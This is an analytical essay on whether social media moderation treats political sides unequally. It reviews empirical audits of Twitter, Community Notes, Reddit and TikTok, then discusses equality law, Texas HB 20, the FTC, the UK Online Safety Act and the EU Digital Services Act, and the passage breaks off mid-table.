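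These panels are good evidence against the claim that "misinformation" is just a label liberals put on conservative opinion. The difference remained when only Republicans did the rating, and it should have disappeared if left-leaning raters had caused it. The panels also gave the New York Post relatively high ratings, so they did not reject conservative media in general. People may distrust an obscure site simply because they have never heard of it, but that would not make Republicans unfair to conservative sites.

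However, the panels judged websites rather than the accounts Twitter suspended. A user could link to an untrustworthy site to criticise it, or share only its accurate stories. More importantly, as Reason points out, nobody outside the company knows exactly why it suspended these accounts. It may have suspended some for threats, spam or automated posting, which the ratings of news sites do not measure. Macpherson notes that a bot-detection program also rated the accounts on the conservative side as more likely to be bots. That could be another neutral reason for the gap, or could reflect errors in the program.

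The similarity between the fourfold difference in links and the 4.4-fold difference in suspensions does not show that one explains the other, because a neutral policy need not keep these ratios equal. If a platform suspends people only after 50 bad links, the result depends on how many people on each side pass 50, and the median user may have shared far fewer. Bias could also exist alongside a real difference in conduct. Suppose a neutral policy would have suspended 15 percent of the Trump supporters, and bias raised this to 19.6 percent. The raw data would look the same as if conduct explained the whole difference in suspensions.

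Mosleh and his colleagues accept most of this. They say their analysis does not rule out bias by the platform, and that unequal suspensions are not evidence for or against it. They also warn that their sample does not represent Americans in general and that the pattern may change over time. But they found a similar association between conservatism and low-quality news in seven other datasets, covering 16 countries between 2016 and 2023.

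### Whose posts receive Community Notes

X's Community Notes lets researchers study misleading posts without relying on fact-checkers. Users write the corrections, and a note appears only if people with different viewpoints approve of it. *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) examined English-language notes written between January 2023 and June 2024, mostly after Elon Musk had presented X as a friendlier place for conservatives.

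Volunteers proposed 218,382 notes, about 60 percent of them on posts by Republicans. Raters from both sides approved 19,569 notes, 13,658 on Republicans' posts and 5,911 on Democrats', a ratio of 2.3 to 1. Democrats wrote the larger share of a random sample of 474,394 posts, so the difference is not explained by Republicans posting more.

The ratio of 2.3 combines two steps:

| | Republicans' posts | Democrats' posts | Ratio |
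|---|---|---|---|
| Share of proposed notes | 60.05% | 39.95% | 1.50 |
| Proposed notes that raters approved | 10.41% | 6.78% | 1.54 |
| Approved notes | 13,658 | 5,911 | 2.31 |

Only the second step requires agreement across viewpoints. If liberals had proposed many unfair notes about Republicans, conservative raters should have rejected many of them, and the approval rate for notes on Republicans' posts should have been lower. The rate was higher, which Renault and colleagues take as evidence that the makeup of the volunteers did not cause the gap.

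Their argument works well against the claim that notes are unfair, but less well against the claim that good notes are missing. A misleading post by a Democrat cannot receive an approved note if nobody writes a good one. If the most careful writers mostly check Republicans, they may produce many accurate notes that conservatives accept, while equally misleading posts by Democrats go uncorrected. The lower approval rate for notes on Democrats' posts might then be due to poor notes. For example, raters approved 13 of the 1,011 notes proposed on Joe Biden's posts.

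Later studies make this concern more concrete. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) found that notes tend to share their writers' leaning, so the collection leans towards whichever side writes more. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) found that the most active raters were also the most politically polarised, though it inferred their politics from their ratings. In simulations, *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) found that the system made fewer mistakes when raters preferred to judge notes from the other side. Approved notes are therefore not a complete count of each side's misleading posts, but these studies don't show that the 2.3 ratio is wrong or which way a correction would move it.

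The study is evidence about users' conduct and about what would happen if a platform punished posts that received notes. It doesn't show how X decides what to remove, because a note leaves the post online.

### Volunteer moderators on Reddit

The clearest evidence of political bias concerns the volunteer moderators on Reddit, who can delete comments in the site's separate forums, called subreddits. Huang, Choi and Wan studied more than a hundred subreddits and found that moderators were more likely to remove comments that opposed their own politics. Huang described the results in an interview published as Godfrey (2024), *U-M study explores how political bias in content moderation on social media*, and said the bias was not limited to one side.

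The data contained more than 600 million comments, according to Dataconomy (2024). On a scale from 0 for a firm Republican to 100 for a firm Democrat, the average user scored 58 and the average moderator 62. We can infer little about any one forum from this small difference, because its moderators may lean much further one way than its commenters.

Some communities seem to treat disagreement itself as a violation. *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* (2019) reports an analysis of 2.8 million removed comments from 100 subreddits. Researchers trained a classifier on each community's removals and looked for comments that at least 85 of the 100 classifiers would have removed. Most of the shared norms were unsurprising, such as rules against racist and misogynistic slurs. But moderators also commonly removed comments expressing opposing views about Donald Trump,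 which meant support in some subreddits and criticism in others.

Totals may not show this kind of bias. Suppose two forums each have 1,000 comments from the left and 1,000 from the right, all equally polite.

| | Left-wing comments removed | Right-wing comments removed |
|---|---|---|
| Forum with left-wing moderators | 50 | 200 |
| Forum with right-wing moderators | 200 | 50 |
| Both forums | 250 of 2,000 | 250 of 2,000 |

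Moderators in both forums remove their opponents' comments four times as often as their allies', but across the site each side loses 12.5 percent of its comments. An auditor who checked only the totals would find that removal was independent of political side. Equal removal rates therefore don't prove neutrality, just as unequal rates don't prove bias.

Whether Reddit should stop this is a separate question. A candidate's supporters have some claim to set the norms of their own forum, much like the "safe space" Binns and colleagues had in mind. That claim is weaker for city forums, the kind of local subreddit Huang's team studied, because people of all parties live in a city.

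### Two audits from 2026

Platforms can also limit a post's reach without removing it, which is harder to detect. Ibrahim and Girmay (2026), in *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, tested the common suspicion that TikTok secretly does this to one political side. In April they followed 67 accounts that took opposing positions on Trump, American immigration enforcement, or Israel and Palestine. They recorded the views of 2,753 videos every hour and measured reach as views per thousand followers.

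When the researchers treated each hourly record as a separate observation, the gaps between sides appeared highly significant. For Israel and Palestine, the p-value was below 10⁻¹⁴⁰. But a video's view count at noon is almost the same as at eleven, so most of those records added no information. Once the researchers reduced the data to one figure per account, no significant gap remained on any topic. They also shuffled the political labels randomly among the accounts, which removed any real effect, and still found a significant gap 95 percent of the time when they used the hourly records.

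Ibrahim and Girmay report only that they found no evidence of moderate or large suppression, and there could still be bias that their sample was too small to detect. Their estimate implies that a randomly chosen pro-Trump account had greater reach than a randomly chosen anti-Trump one about 54 percent of the time, where 50 percent would be even. The confidence interval runs from 33 to about 75 percent. Views also depend on what audiences want to watch, and public data cannot separate this effect from that of TikTok's own choices.

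The warning about counting also applies to the YouTube study. It had 84,068 comments, but political leaning varied only across 91 channels. A few unusual channels could have strongly influenced the raw gap, and the estimates may be less precise than reported.

The second audit raises a problem for the view that conduct alone explains unequal removal rates. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), trained native speakers labeled 540,000 tweets posted on one day in September 2022. Five months later, 80 percent of the hateful tweets were still online. Across the team's analyses, hateful tweets disappeared at most 2.8 percentage points more often than comparable tweets without hate, while the difference for scams was 29 points.

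Different conduct leads to different removal rates only to the extent that a platform enforces its rule. If hateful tweets were 2.8 percentage points more likely to disappear than other tweets, even a 10-point difference between the two sides' shares of hateful tweets would produce a gap of only 0.28 points in removal rates. The actual difference in shares must have been far smaller, since about 0.29 percent of all tweets were hateful. Hate speech can therefore explain very little of any overall gap in removals on Twitter at that time.

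This does not refute the study of suspended accounts, which covered an earlier period and a different kind of conduct. One side may also have posted more scams or spam, which Twitter did remove. But a platform's defender should show that the platform enforced a rule before using that rule to explain a gap in removal rates. Tonneau and colleagues could not always distinguish Twitter's removals from users' own deletions, so its enforcement may have been even weaker.

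### When the labels are wrong

Nearly all these studies infer people's politics from hashtags, the accounts they follow or the sites they share. Mistakes in those labels usually make a real gap look smaller. Suppose two sides post equally often, and a platform removes 10 percent of side A's posts and 5 percent of side B's. An auditor assigns 80 percent of the posts on each side correctly. A fifth of the posts in the auditor's "A" group then really come from B, and the reverse, so the observed removal rates are

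0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 5% = 9% for A, and

0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 10% = 6% for B.

The true gap is 5 percentage points, but the auditor sees a gap of 3, and a ratio of 1.5 instead of 2. In general, if a fraction *a* of the labels on each side is correct, the observed gap is (2*a* − 1) times the true gap. An auditor who knows that *a* is 0.8 can divide the 3 points by 0.6 to recover the true 5. If *a* is 0.5, the labels are no better than chance and the observed gap is zero.

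Random errors in labeling users' party may have lowered some of the ratios in the Community Notes study. The ratio was 2.3 when Renault and colleagues combined several methods of inferring party, but 2.1 or 1.7 when they used only one. If 2.3 were correct, random errors in about 17 percent of the labels would reduce it to 1.7. The methods also covered different sets of users, so labeling errors may not fully explain the difference.

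The YouTube labels recorded the video's political leaning rather than the commenter's. If 70 percent of commenters shared the video's politics and moderators responded only to the commenter's politics, the observed gap in removal rates would be 0.4 times the true gap between left-wing and right-wing commenters. The matched result would then be compatible with a true gap of about 0.4 percentage points in either direction, or roughly a sixth of the average removal rate.

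The correction assumes that errors are equally common on both sides and unrelated to removal, which may not be true. A program that classifies angry language as conservative would mislabel angry liberals more often than calm ones. Moderators are also more likely to remove angry liberals' posts, so the mislabeling could create a gap in removal rates where none existed.

An auditor's errors about which posts break the rule can also create a false gap. Suppose a platform removes 80 percent of violating posts and 10 percent of acceptable ones from each side, so it satisfies separation. A fifth of side A's posts and a tenth of side B's are violations. An auditor correctly judges 80 percent of violating posts and 80 percent of acceptable ones. Out of 100 posts from A, the auditor marks 32 as violating, of which 16 are acceptable. Out of 100 from B, the auditor marks 26, of which 18 are acceptable.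 The platform removed 45 percent of the marked posts from A but only 32 percent of those from B. It appears biased against A because a larger share of the marked posts from A are real violations.

Inaccurate political labels therefore tend to hide a platform's bias, while inaccurate labels for rule-breaking can make a fair platform look biased. A study with both problems could understate or overstate bias, and adding more posts would not correct the error.

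### Data that would settle the question

An auditor would first need the removed posts and a sample of similar posts that stayed up. Jiang and colleagues recommended that platforms keep deleted comments behind a notice, with the author's name hidden, so that anyone could read the comment and see which policy it had broken. For threats or private information, giving access only to approved researchers would be safer than a public archive.

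The auditor would also need to know who made each removal and why. Knowing who made it would separate the company's decisions from those of a channel owner or the author, which neither the YouTube nor the Twitter hate speech data could fully do. The stated reasons are limited evidence, because a biased moderator can cite a neutral rule, but they would still show whether a gap came from hate speech, misinformation or spam. The auditor could then have people from both parties judge the posts in that category.

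Randomized review could test whether an author's politics affects moderation decisions. A platform would have reviewers judge conservative and liberal posts, showing the author's name and profile on a randomly chosen half and hiding them on the rest. If reviewers removed more conservative posts when they could see the author, but not more liberal posts, the author's politics would be the likely cause. Random assignment would balance the groups, so the test would avoid disputes over which controls are legitimate.

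A large company has the resources to run such a test. It would need about 8,100 posts in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the removal rate from 5 to 6 percent. With borderline posts, about half of which reviewers remove, it would need about 1,600 per group to have the same chance of detecting a rise from 50 to 55 percent.

However, hiding the author of a post does not hide its viewpoint. *Polarization by Default* (2026) asked language models to select posts to recommend, giving them the text but no information about who wrote it. Left-leaning authors' share of the selected posts was about 9 percentage points higher than their share of the pool, even though right-leaning authors were the largest group in the pool. The models may have been responding to opinions, topics or style. A review that hides authors should therefore also include some posts rewritten to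 attack the other side.

Outsiders can get only some of this data. Macpherson reports that X publishes the notes and ratings from Community Notes but has restricted other access and raised its fees, and that Meta has closed CrowdTangle, a tool researchers used to follow public posts. Some subreddits publish their moderators' actions. *Throwaway Accounts and Moderation on Reddit* (2025) used such logs, which listed 5,685 removed comments and 3,374 that moderators had reviewed and approved. The approvals are useful because they show what the same moderators chose to leave up, but communities that publish their logs may be more careful than those that don't.

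The European Union's Digital Services Act goes further by requiring platforms to give users a reason when they restrict a post. Larger platforms must also send these statements to a public database. In *When Transparency Falls Short*, Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.58 billion of the recorded actions, which eight platforms had reported over eight months around the 2024 European elections, and found no significant change in enforcement patterns around the vote. The entries give the type of restriction, the ground for it and whether software was involved. They do not include the post or its author's politics, so they are not enough on their own to compare how a platform treats opposing political sides.

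The Act also allows approved researchers to request internal data from the largest platforms to study systemic risks in the EU, including risks to free expression and elections. A researcher could ask for removed posts and the reasons for removing them. A randomized test of a platform's own reviewers would still need the company's cooperation, because the company controls what the reviewers see.

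## Should political opinion count as a protected characteristic?

Even perfect data from inside a platform would show only how it treats each political side, not whether unequal treatment is wrong. If a platform removed posts because the users who wrote them were Black, nobody would have to explain the objection, but someone who objects to the same treatment of conservatives or socialists has to explain why political opinion deserves similar protection.

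Religion, like politics, is a matter of belief. People change their religion, argue about it and draw conclusions from it about how others should live. Most anti-discrimination laws still protect it, so an argument against protecting political opinion is too broad if it would also exclude religion.

### Four arguments and how religion fares under them

The fact that people can choose their political opinions doesn't justify protecting religion but not politics. Opponents of protecting political opinion often argue that nobody chooses their race, while people can change their political views. But people can also change their religion, and courts don't reject a Catholic's discrimination claim because she could have become a Methodist. American law also protects marital status and pregnancy, which many people choose. A better version of the argument is that some convictions are so central to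 a person's life that it would be cruel to make a job depend on giving them up. This would cover religion and lifelong pacifism but not a view about parking charges, so it may separate deep convictions from passing opinions.

A second argument is historical. Legislators listed race and sex because employers, landlords and governments had excluded people on those grounds for generations. Political groups have suffered too, as when Americans suspected of communism lost their jobs in the 1940s and 1950s. But a political movement can win an election and change the law, which a small ethnic minority usually can't. Religion also complicates this argument, because the law protects Christians in mostly Christian countries as fully as it protects Sikhs. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the US Supreme Court confirmed that workers from majority groups don't face a higher standard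 of proof in job discrimination cases. A history of exclusion therefore helps explain why the law protects a trait, but the protection isn't limited to the groups that were excluded. That history also differs between countries for political opinion, so a legislature in Belfast might reasonably reach a different answer from one in Ohio.

A more serious difficulty is that a moderator has to consider what a post says, whereas a bank can ignore an applicant's religion and party because it has no use for either. Praise for a massacre expresses a viewpoint, and nobody can apply a rule against such praise without considering that viewpoint. The same is true of religion. A restaurant that turns away Muslims discriminates, but a moderator who removes a sermon calling for the murder of unbelievers is judging what the sermon says, even if the preacher sincerely believes it.

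This suggests protecting the author more strongly than the post. A platform that closes an account because its owner belongs to a lawful party, whatever the owner writes there, acts like the restaurant. Author and post can't always be separated, though. If a platform removed every post that said "Jesus is Lord", most people would call that religious discrimination, even though the platform looked only at the text. Some statements are so closely tied to a belief that banning them amounts to excluding the believers, and "vote for" followed by a candidate's name may be a political example.

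The fourth argument, which John Stuart Mill made in *On Liberty* (1859), is that silencing an opinion harms everyone who might have heard it, because they lose the chance to correct an error or to understand a truth better. This is a good reason to want many views on a platform, and it doesn't depend on any trait of the author. But it supports a duty to keep a wide range of views available, which differs from a ban on discriminating against individuals. Listeners gain almost nothing from the thousandth copy of a slogan, whereas the thousandth applicant whom a bank refuses because of race suffers as much as the first. The argument also doesn't explain why the law protects a religious employee even if her colleagues never hear about her faith. A platform can sometimes meet its duty to listeners by removing abuse that drives people away.

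There is therefore a fairly strong case for stopping companies from refusing people jobs, loans or accounts because of their politics. The case for banning platforms from ever judging a post's viewpoint is much weaker.

### What equality laws cover

Legislators have not consistently distinguished political opinion from other traits, and several laws that list it as a protected characteristic don't apply to a company that removes a post.

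| Law | Does it cover political opinion? | Does it bind a platform that removes a post? |
|---|---|---|
| US Civil Rights Act of 1964 | No, though it covers religion | Rarely, because its rules for businesses open to the public concern places |
| EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, Article 21 | Yes | Not directly, because it addresses EU institutions and member states |
| European Convention on Human Rights, Article 14 | Yes | No, because it binds states |
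| Equality Act 2010 (Great Britain) | Some political philosophies | Possibly, because it covers services to the public |
| Fair Employment and Treatment Order 1998 (Northern Ireland) | Yes | Possibly, for the same reason |
| District of Columbia Human Rights Act | Party affiliation | Possibly on its wording, but federal law is a major obstacle |

In the United States, Congress has protected federal civil servants from decisions based on party affiliation, and the First Amendment limits what public employers can do, but neither protects users of private platforms. Federal public accommodations law covers religion, yet even that protection has been of little use online. In *Noah v. AOL Time Warner* (2003), a Muslim subscriber sued America Online for failing to stop harassment in its chat rooms. A federal court in Virginia dismissed the claim because a chat room was not a place of public accommodation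 and Section 230 protected the company. Adding political opinion to the same law would not have given a conservative subscriber a better claim.

Some cities go further and forbid businesses open to the public to discriminate by political ideology (Seattle) or party affiliation (the District of Columbia). The activist group Freedom Watch used the District's law against Google, Facebook, Twitter and Apple, but a federal appeals court held in 2020 that the law covered only physical places. The District has since extended its definition to businesses with no physical location there. Section 230 and the First Amendment would still be obstacles to most claims about removed posts. Protecting party affiliation would also leave out many viewpoints, since a person can oppose vaccines or abortion without endorsing any party.

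In at least one case, a court has applied state law to a platform's automated choices, though the trait at issue was age, which few people dispute as a protected characteristic. In *Liapes v. Facebook*, a California appeals court allowed discrimination claims over advertisements that Facebook had not shown to users of certain ages. Cathy Gellis, writing in Techdirt in August 2026, objects that advertisements are expression, not services, and that Section 230 should have protected the company. The case concerned who saw an advertisement, which is quite different from deleting a user's post.

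The text of European law gives political opinion more protection. Article 21 of the EU Charter forbids discrimination on grounds that include "religion or belief, political or any other opinion". Of these grounds, however, the EU directive on equality at work covers only religion or belief, which the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the *WABE* case (2021) is separate from political opinion. Employees and platform users therefore depend on national law for protection against discrimination over their political opinions.

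Article 14 of the European Convention also names political opinion, but it applies only in combination with another Convention right, such as free expression, and it binds governments. Governments may still have to protect people from private companies. In *Redfearn v. United Kingdom* (2012), a bus driver had lost his job after winning a council seat for the far-right British National Party. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation because British law gave him no way to challenge a dismissal over politics until he had worked there for a year. Parliament then removed that waiting period. But in *Appleby v. United Kingdom* (2003), the court ruled that the state did not have to open a privately owned shopping centre to campaigners who wanted to collect signatures there, since they could still reach people in other ways. A platform could make the same argument about a user who can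 post elsewhere.

British law has the most detailed test for separating convictions from opinions. The Equality Act protects "philosophical belief", and in *Grainger v. Nicholson* (2009), a case about a manager's belief in man-made climate change, an appeal tribunal set out what qualifies. The person must genuinely hold the belief, and it must be more than an opinion based on the information available at the time, concern a weighty part of human life, be serious and coherent, and be worthy of respect in a democratic society. The judge thought that support for a political party might fail this test but that belief in socialism or free-market capitalism might pass. This distinction is close to the better version of the argument from choice.

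The same law distinguishes a belief from the way someone expresses it. In *Higgs v. Farmor's School* (2025), a school dismissed an employee over Facebook posts about how schools teach gender and same-sex relationships. The Court of Appeal held that an employer can't dismiss someone merely for expressing a protected belief. It may act if the way they expressed it was objectionable, but its response must be proportionate. A platform that followed this approach could ban insults but not the belief itself.

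Northern Ireland, where political and religious divisions have largely coincided, protects political opinion in employment and services. A case from there, *Lee v. Ashers Baking Company* (2018), clearly distinguished objecting to a person from objecting to a message. A bakery had refused to make a cake with the words "Support Gay Marriage". The UK Supreme Court found no unlawful discrimination, because the owners objected to the message and would have refused it to any customer. A platform that removes a slogan no matter who posts it could rely on this reasoning, although a platform only hosts the words, while the bakers would have had to write them.

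### Texas's ban on viewpoint discrimination

Texas's House Bill 20 (HB 20), passed in 2021, protects the message as well as the person. It covers platforms with more than 50 million monthly users in the United States. The *Second Amended Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025), filed by NetChoice and CCIA, the two trade associations challenging the law, quotes its main ban: a platform may not restrict a user or a post because of the viewpoint of the user, the post or anyone else. The ban covers removing a post, demonetising it or reducing its reach.

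HB 20 does not define "viewpoint". It lets platforms remove unlawful posts, incitement to crime, and specific threats that target people for protected characteristics such as race, religion or sex, but it has no general exception for hate speech. A platform could treat praise and condemnation of Nazism alike by banning the whole subject, but its users would then lose the condemnation too.

The federal appeals court for Texas upheld the law in September 2022. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *NetChoice LLC v. Paxton*, the court compared platforms to conduits that carry information, not to newspapers that choose what to print. On this view, a platform has no right to remove a conservative's post, just as a telephone company has no right to cut off a conservative's call.

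The U.S. Supreme Court's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024) rejected that comparison for the main feeds of sites such as Facebook and YouTube. Justice Elena Kagan reasoned that choosing and arranging other people's posts is itself expression, as Lawfare explains, so a state that forces a platform to include a post changes what the platform expresses. Just Security adds that, in her view, this holds even if the platform excludes only a handful of messages. Texas had defended its law as a way to balance the mix of speech. In a passage quoted by Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *NetChoice and the "Informational Interest"*, Kagan agreed that states are right to want the public to have access to many views. But she wrote that "it is no job for government to decide what counts as the right balance". In American law, then, a platform can use the argument from listeners to guide its own policy,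 but a state can't use it to justify controlling the platform's feed.

This reasoning may also limit laws about protected characteristics. In one precedent, the organisers of a Boston parade excluded a gay group, even though Massachusetts law forbade discrimination by sexual orientation. The Supreme Court sided with the organisers in 1995 because including the group would have changed the parade's message. The Congressional Research Service contrasts such cases with one in which a state could make a shopping centre admit students who wanted to hand out pamphlets. An American platform might therefore have a constitutional defence even if its content rules disfavoured a religion. That defence would be weaker if the platform closed people's accounts because of their religion, since it would then be excluding people rather than messages.

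The Court sent the case back without striking HB 20 down, because the lower courts had not considered how the law affects the platforms' other functions, such as direct messages. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether a human being makes an expressive choice when a company tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and a language model decides what is hateful. The trade associations stress in their complaint that people create the platforms' moderation policies and write the algorithms that carry them out. That argument is convincing for a model that applies a long written policy, but less so for one that receives a single word and has to decide what it covers.

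In November 2024 the appeals court returned the case to a district judge, who must establish how the platforms' algorithms and reviewers work. The plaintiffs have since added a narrower claim about eight named services, including Reddit and X, and filed a brief on the law's scope in August 2025, according to CCIA's *Litigation to Protect Online Speech*. The Clearinghouse listed the case as ongoing as of July 2026. NetChoice says the Supreme Court left the injunction against the law in place.

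Florida passed a similar law in 2021, and the Supreme Court sent that case back to the lower courts too. In June 2026 Judge Robert Hinkle refused to rule for either side without a trial, although he thought the law "literally impossible" to obey, according to Techdirt's *Judge Says Florida's Social Media Law Is "Literally Impossible" To Obey* (2026). The Supreme Court's opinion strongly suggests that a state can't make viewpoint a protected characteristic in a platform's feed, but five years after both laws passed, neither case has produced a final judgment.

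### The Federal Trade Commission and broken promises

The FTC has tried an approach that doesn't require political opinion to be a protected characteristic. Federal law forbids companies to deceive consumers, and a platform that promises neutrality but favours one side may be deceiving its users. Casper (2025) reported in February that the agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had opened an inquiry into whether technology companies broke the law by "silencing and intimidating Americans". According to a comment from George Mason University's Program on Economics & Privacy (2025), the agency asked people how platforms "deny or degrade" access because of what users say or whom they associate with, including off the platform. Macpherson (2025), in *The Conservative Political Playbook Driving the FTC Platform Censorship Inquiry*, objected that the agency took disproportionate treatment for granted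 in its questions.

Ferguson applied the theory to Apple in February 2026. He warned the company that it might be breaking consumer law if its terms of service promised neutrality while Apple News suppressed outlets for their politics, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), the campaign group whose study had prompted the complaint. He presented the issue as misleading customers, not censorship.

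YouTube may be the first real test. The FTC has been investigating whether YouTube broke its own rules when it removed or demoted videos and suspended accounts, and whether users signed up believing they could post things that it later took down. By late August the agency was in the final stage of preparing a possible lawsuit, according to Dmytro Syzov's *The US Federal Trade Commission Is Investigating YouTube over Social Media Policy* (2026), published in Ukrainian. The report relies on unnamed people familiar with the investigation, which it says could still end without action. Ferguson had told an audience in Aspen that month that companies may choose their policies but must then follow them.

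This policy demands one rule for everybody, not equal losses or a particular mix of views. It protects a viewpoint only as far as the platform has promised to. A platform could avoid liability by promising less, or by announcing that it prefers one side, so the policy may reward vague terms of service. The agency would also have to show that a platform treated similar posts differently, which researchers have found very hard to do.

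The US Federal Trade Commission has come closer to treating viewpoint as a protected characteristic in advertising. When the advertising groups Omnicom and Interpublic merged, it proposed an order that would, according to the law firm Steptoe, stop them from steering clients' spending based on publishers' politics. The order binds only those two companies, which agreed to it in a settlement.

Critics question both the legal basis for such cases and the motive behind them. *Fake News*, a legal paper from George Mason University, argues that a case over the alleged censorship of conservatives would probably fail because the agency could not meet the legal tests for deception or unfairness. The International Center for Law & Economics' *The New Jawboning* (2026) argues that such actions replace many private judgements with the government's political preferences. The second objection is hard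 to dismiss, because an agency can favour a viewpoint by choosing which broken promises to pursue, even if the rule it enforces is neutral.

### Britain's duty to treat political opinions alike

The UK's *Online Safety Act 2023, Section 17* (2023) requires the largest services to consider the importance of free expression when they decide whether to remove political content or act against the user who posted it. Their systems for doing so must "apply in the same way to a wide diversity of political opinion". The services must also explain their policies in their terms of service and apply them consistently.

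The wording concerns how a system works, so a service would not break the duty merely because one party's supporters broke its rules more often and lost more posts. The service also would not have to reproduce the electorate's mix of opinions. "A wide diversity" does not mean every opinion, though the section does not list which opinions count.

The duty applies only to what the Act calls Category 1 services, and for more than two years there was no official list of them. Ofcom, the communications regulator, published its register in July 2026, along with draft rules for services such as Facebook, TikTok and Snapchat, according to SCL's *Ofcom publishes rules for categorised services under Online Safety Act* (2026). The consultation closed on October 2, and Ofcom plans to publish its final decisions in 2027, so the detailed requirements are still proposals.

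A platform first has to recognise political content. Ofcom's *Indicative Factors Guidance* (2026), a draft that services would not have to follow, suggests considering a post's subject, its purpose, who posted it and where it appears. The content need not be about political parties, and Ofcom's examples include council policy, the monarchy, economic models and the role of the family. A politician's post about a family celebration would probably not count, nor would a post about a foreign dispute of purely local interest. Ofcom warns against relying too heavily on who owns the account, because politicians can post about anything and unknown users can make serious political arguments.

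Under the draft code, according to the law firm Wiggin (2026), a service would also need internal policies on how it weighs free expression in its decisions, and would have to train its moderators to apply them. It would review successful user appeals over political content for signs that it had applied its policies inconsistently. Under the Act, a service that follows the code's measures counts as having met the duty. Ofcom would therefore judge compliance mostly by a company's policies, training and reviews, and would not need to compare removal rates between political sides.

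The review of appeals is the only one of these measures that examines results, and it could mislead. Suppose a platform wrongly removes 100 posts from each of two sides and decides 90 percent of appeals correctly. If 40 percent of side A's authors appeal but only 10 percent of side B's do, A wins 36 appeals and B wins 9. The platform would seem to treat A four times as badly, although it made the same number of mistakes about both. If it had wrongly removed 400 of B's posts, each side would have won 36 appeals and the review would have found no difference. A random sample of removals would avoid this problem, because it doesn't depend on who complains. Reviewing appeals against removal also misses abuse that the platform wrongly left up.

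### The Digital Services Act

The EU has no provision quite like section 17, but two articles of its Digital Services Act make the Charter relevant to content moderation. Article 14 requires online services to describe their restrictions in their terms, including any automated decisions. It also requires them to enforce those terms in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner", with due regard for users' fundamental rights under the Charter. Because those rights include freedom from discrimination by political opinion, a user can argue that one-sided enforcement breaches the article, even though the Charter doesn't bind the platform directly. However, "due regard" is a weaker duty than a ban on such discrimination, and a company can also cite its own freedom to conduct a business.

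National courts had already begun to connect such rights with private platforms. Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that Facebook could remove lawful posts under its hate speech rules, but that it needed an objective reason, had to tell users about removals, and had to hear them before suspending an account. In 2024 an Amsterdam court ruled for Danny Mekić, whose account X had restricted after he posted about a proposed EU law against child abuse material. He won because X had failed to explain the restriction properly and had broken its contract with him, so he did not need to show that X had objected to his opinion.

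Article 34 of the Digital Services Act applies to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. At least once a year, they must assess the risks their systems pose to fundamental rights, public debate and elections. The article expressly names the Charter's ban on discrimination, which covers both race and political opinion, so this is one of the few places in law where the two fall under the same duty. The services must consider how their moderation and recommendation systems contribute to each risk, take reasonable steps to reduce it, and pay for an independent audit.

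This fits the argument from listeners, because it concerns a system's effects on everyone and doesn't give each author a right to stay online. But the company initially decides how to measure the risk. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover. It imposed its first fine under the Act, €120 million on X, in December 2025. That decision concerned misleading verification badges, advertising records and researchers' access to data, so it did not settle what counts as political discrimination.

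### Testing for bias without knowing people's politics

Complying with these laws may conflict with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which treats political opinions as sensitive data, along with race, religion and health. Article 9 forbids companies to process such data about identifiable people unless an exception applies. To compare groups of users in Europe, a platform would need a legal justification for sorting them by the pages they engage with, as Facebook's American policy team did.

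An unreliable model of users' politics is poor evidence and legally risky, even if its labels are called guesses. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that data can be sensitive even if it reveals a protected fact only indirectly. In a 2023 case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the court added that the ban on processing sensitive data applies whether or not the inferred information is correct.

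One exception covers information that people have clearly made public themselves. It probably covers a public post that says "I'm voting Green". It is much less likely to cover a prediction based on someone's likes or the videos they watched, because that person never chose to disclose how they vote. An audit that used only open declarations would miss most users and overrepresent the most outspoken.

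In Britain, the Data Protection Act 2018 lets organisations use sensitive data to check whether they treat groups equally, but this covers only data on race or ethnic origin, religious or philosophical belief, health and sexual orientation, and not political opinion. A platform could argue that its duties under section 17 give it another legal basis, but it could not rely on the exception for equality monitoring. The EU's AI Act has a similar gap. It allows some use of sensitive data to correct bias in "high-risk" systems, which include hiring and credit scoring but not ordinary content moderation. In November 2025 the Commission proposed extending that permission to other AI systems, which would include moderation classifiers.

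An auditor can often study how moderation treats a viewpoint without collecting personal data about the author, because the viewpoint is expressed in the post itself. For example, the auditor can invent test posts that differ only in their political side and contain nobody's personal data. However, these posts can't show how moderation affects real users or whether reviewers are influenced by the name on an account.

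To check whether wrongful removals affect one political side more than the other, a platform could ask volunteers for explicit consent to collect their political views. Randomised response, a survey method from the 1960s, offers some protection to people who hesitate to tell a company how they vote. Each volunteer uses a private random device that tells them to report their true side with a probability of 75 percent and the opposite side otherwise, so no single answer reveals anyone's politics for certain. The false reports shrink the gap an auditor measures, just as mistaken political labels do. If the two sides are equally large, a true gap of 5 percentage points in wrongful removals would appear as 2.5 points.

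The auditor knows the error rate because the method sets it, and can double the measured gap to recover the true one. This requires a sample about four times as large for the same precision. The platform would still need consent, since an answer with a 75 percent chance of being correct reveals something about a person, and volunteers may differ from everyone else. But the method could measure a gap between political sides without giving the platform a reliable list of who belongs to each.

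## Can a moderation system protect groups and balance viewpoints at once?

A platform may learn from an audit that it removes more posts from one political side, and then find that the extra posts are attacks on a protected group. This is likely because some political opinions are about protected groups. People disagree about immigration, same-sex marriage and the treatment of transgender people, and some of them insult the people concerned. If one side does this more often, moderators enforcing a rule against attacking a group will remove more of that side's posts, even if the rule never mentions politics and they apply it perfectly.

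A rule against spam can also affect some viewpoints more than others, but spammers can follow it and still express their opinions. Someone who believes a group is inferior can't easily express that opinion without attacking the group.

### Forty attacks or forty acceptable posts

Suppose two sides each write 1,000 posts about a protected group. Side A attacks the group in 70 of its posts and side B in 30, and the platform can recognise every attack.

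| Policy | Removed from A | Removed from B | Attacks left up | Acceptable posts removed |
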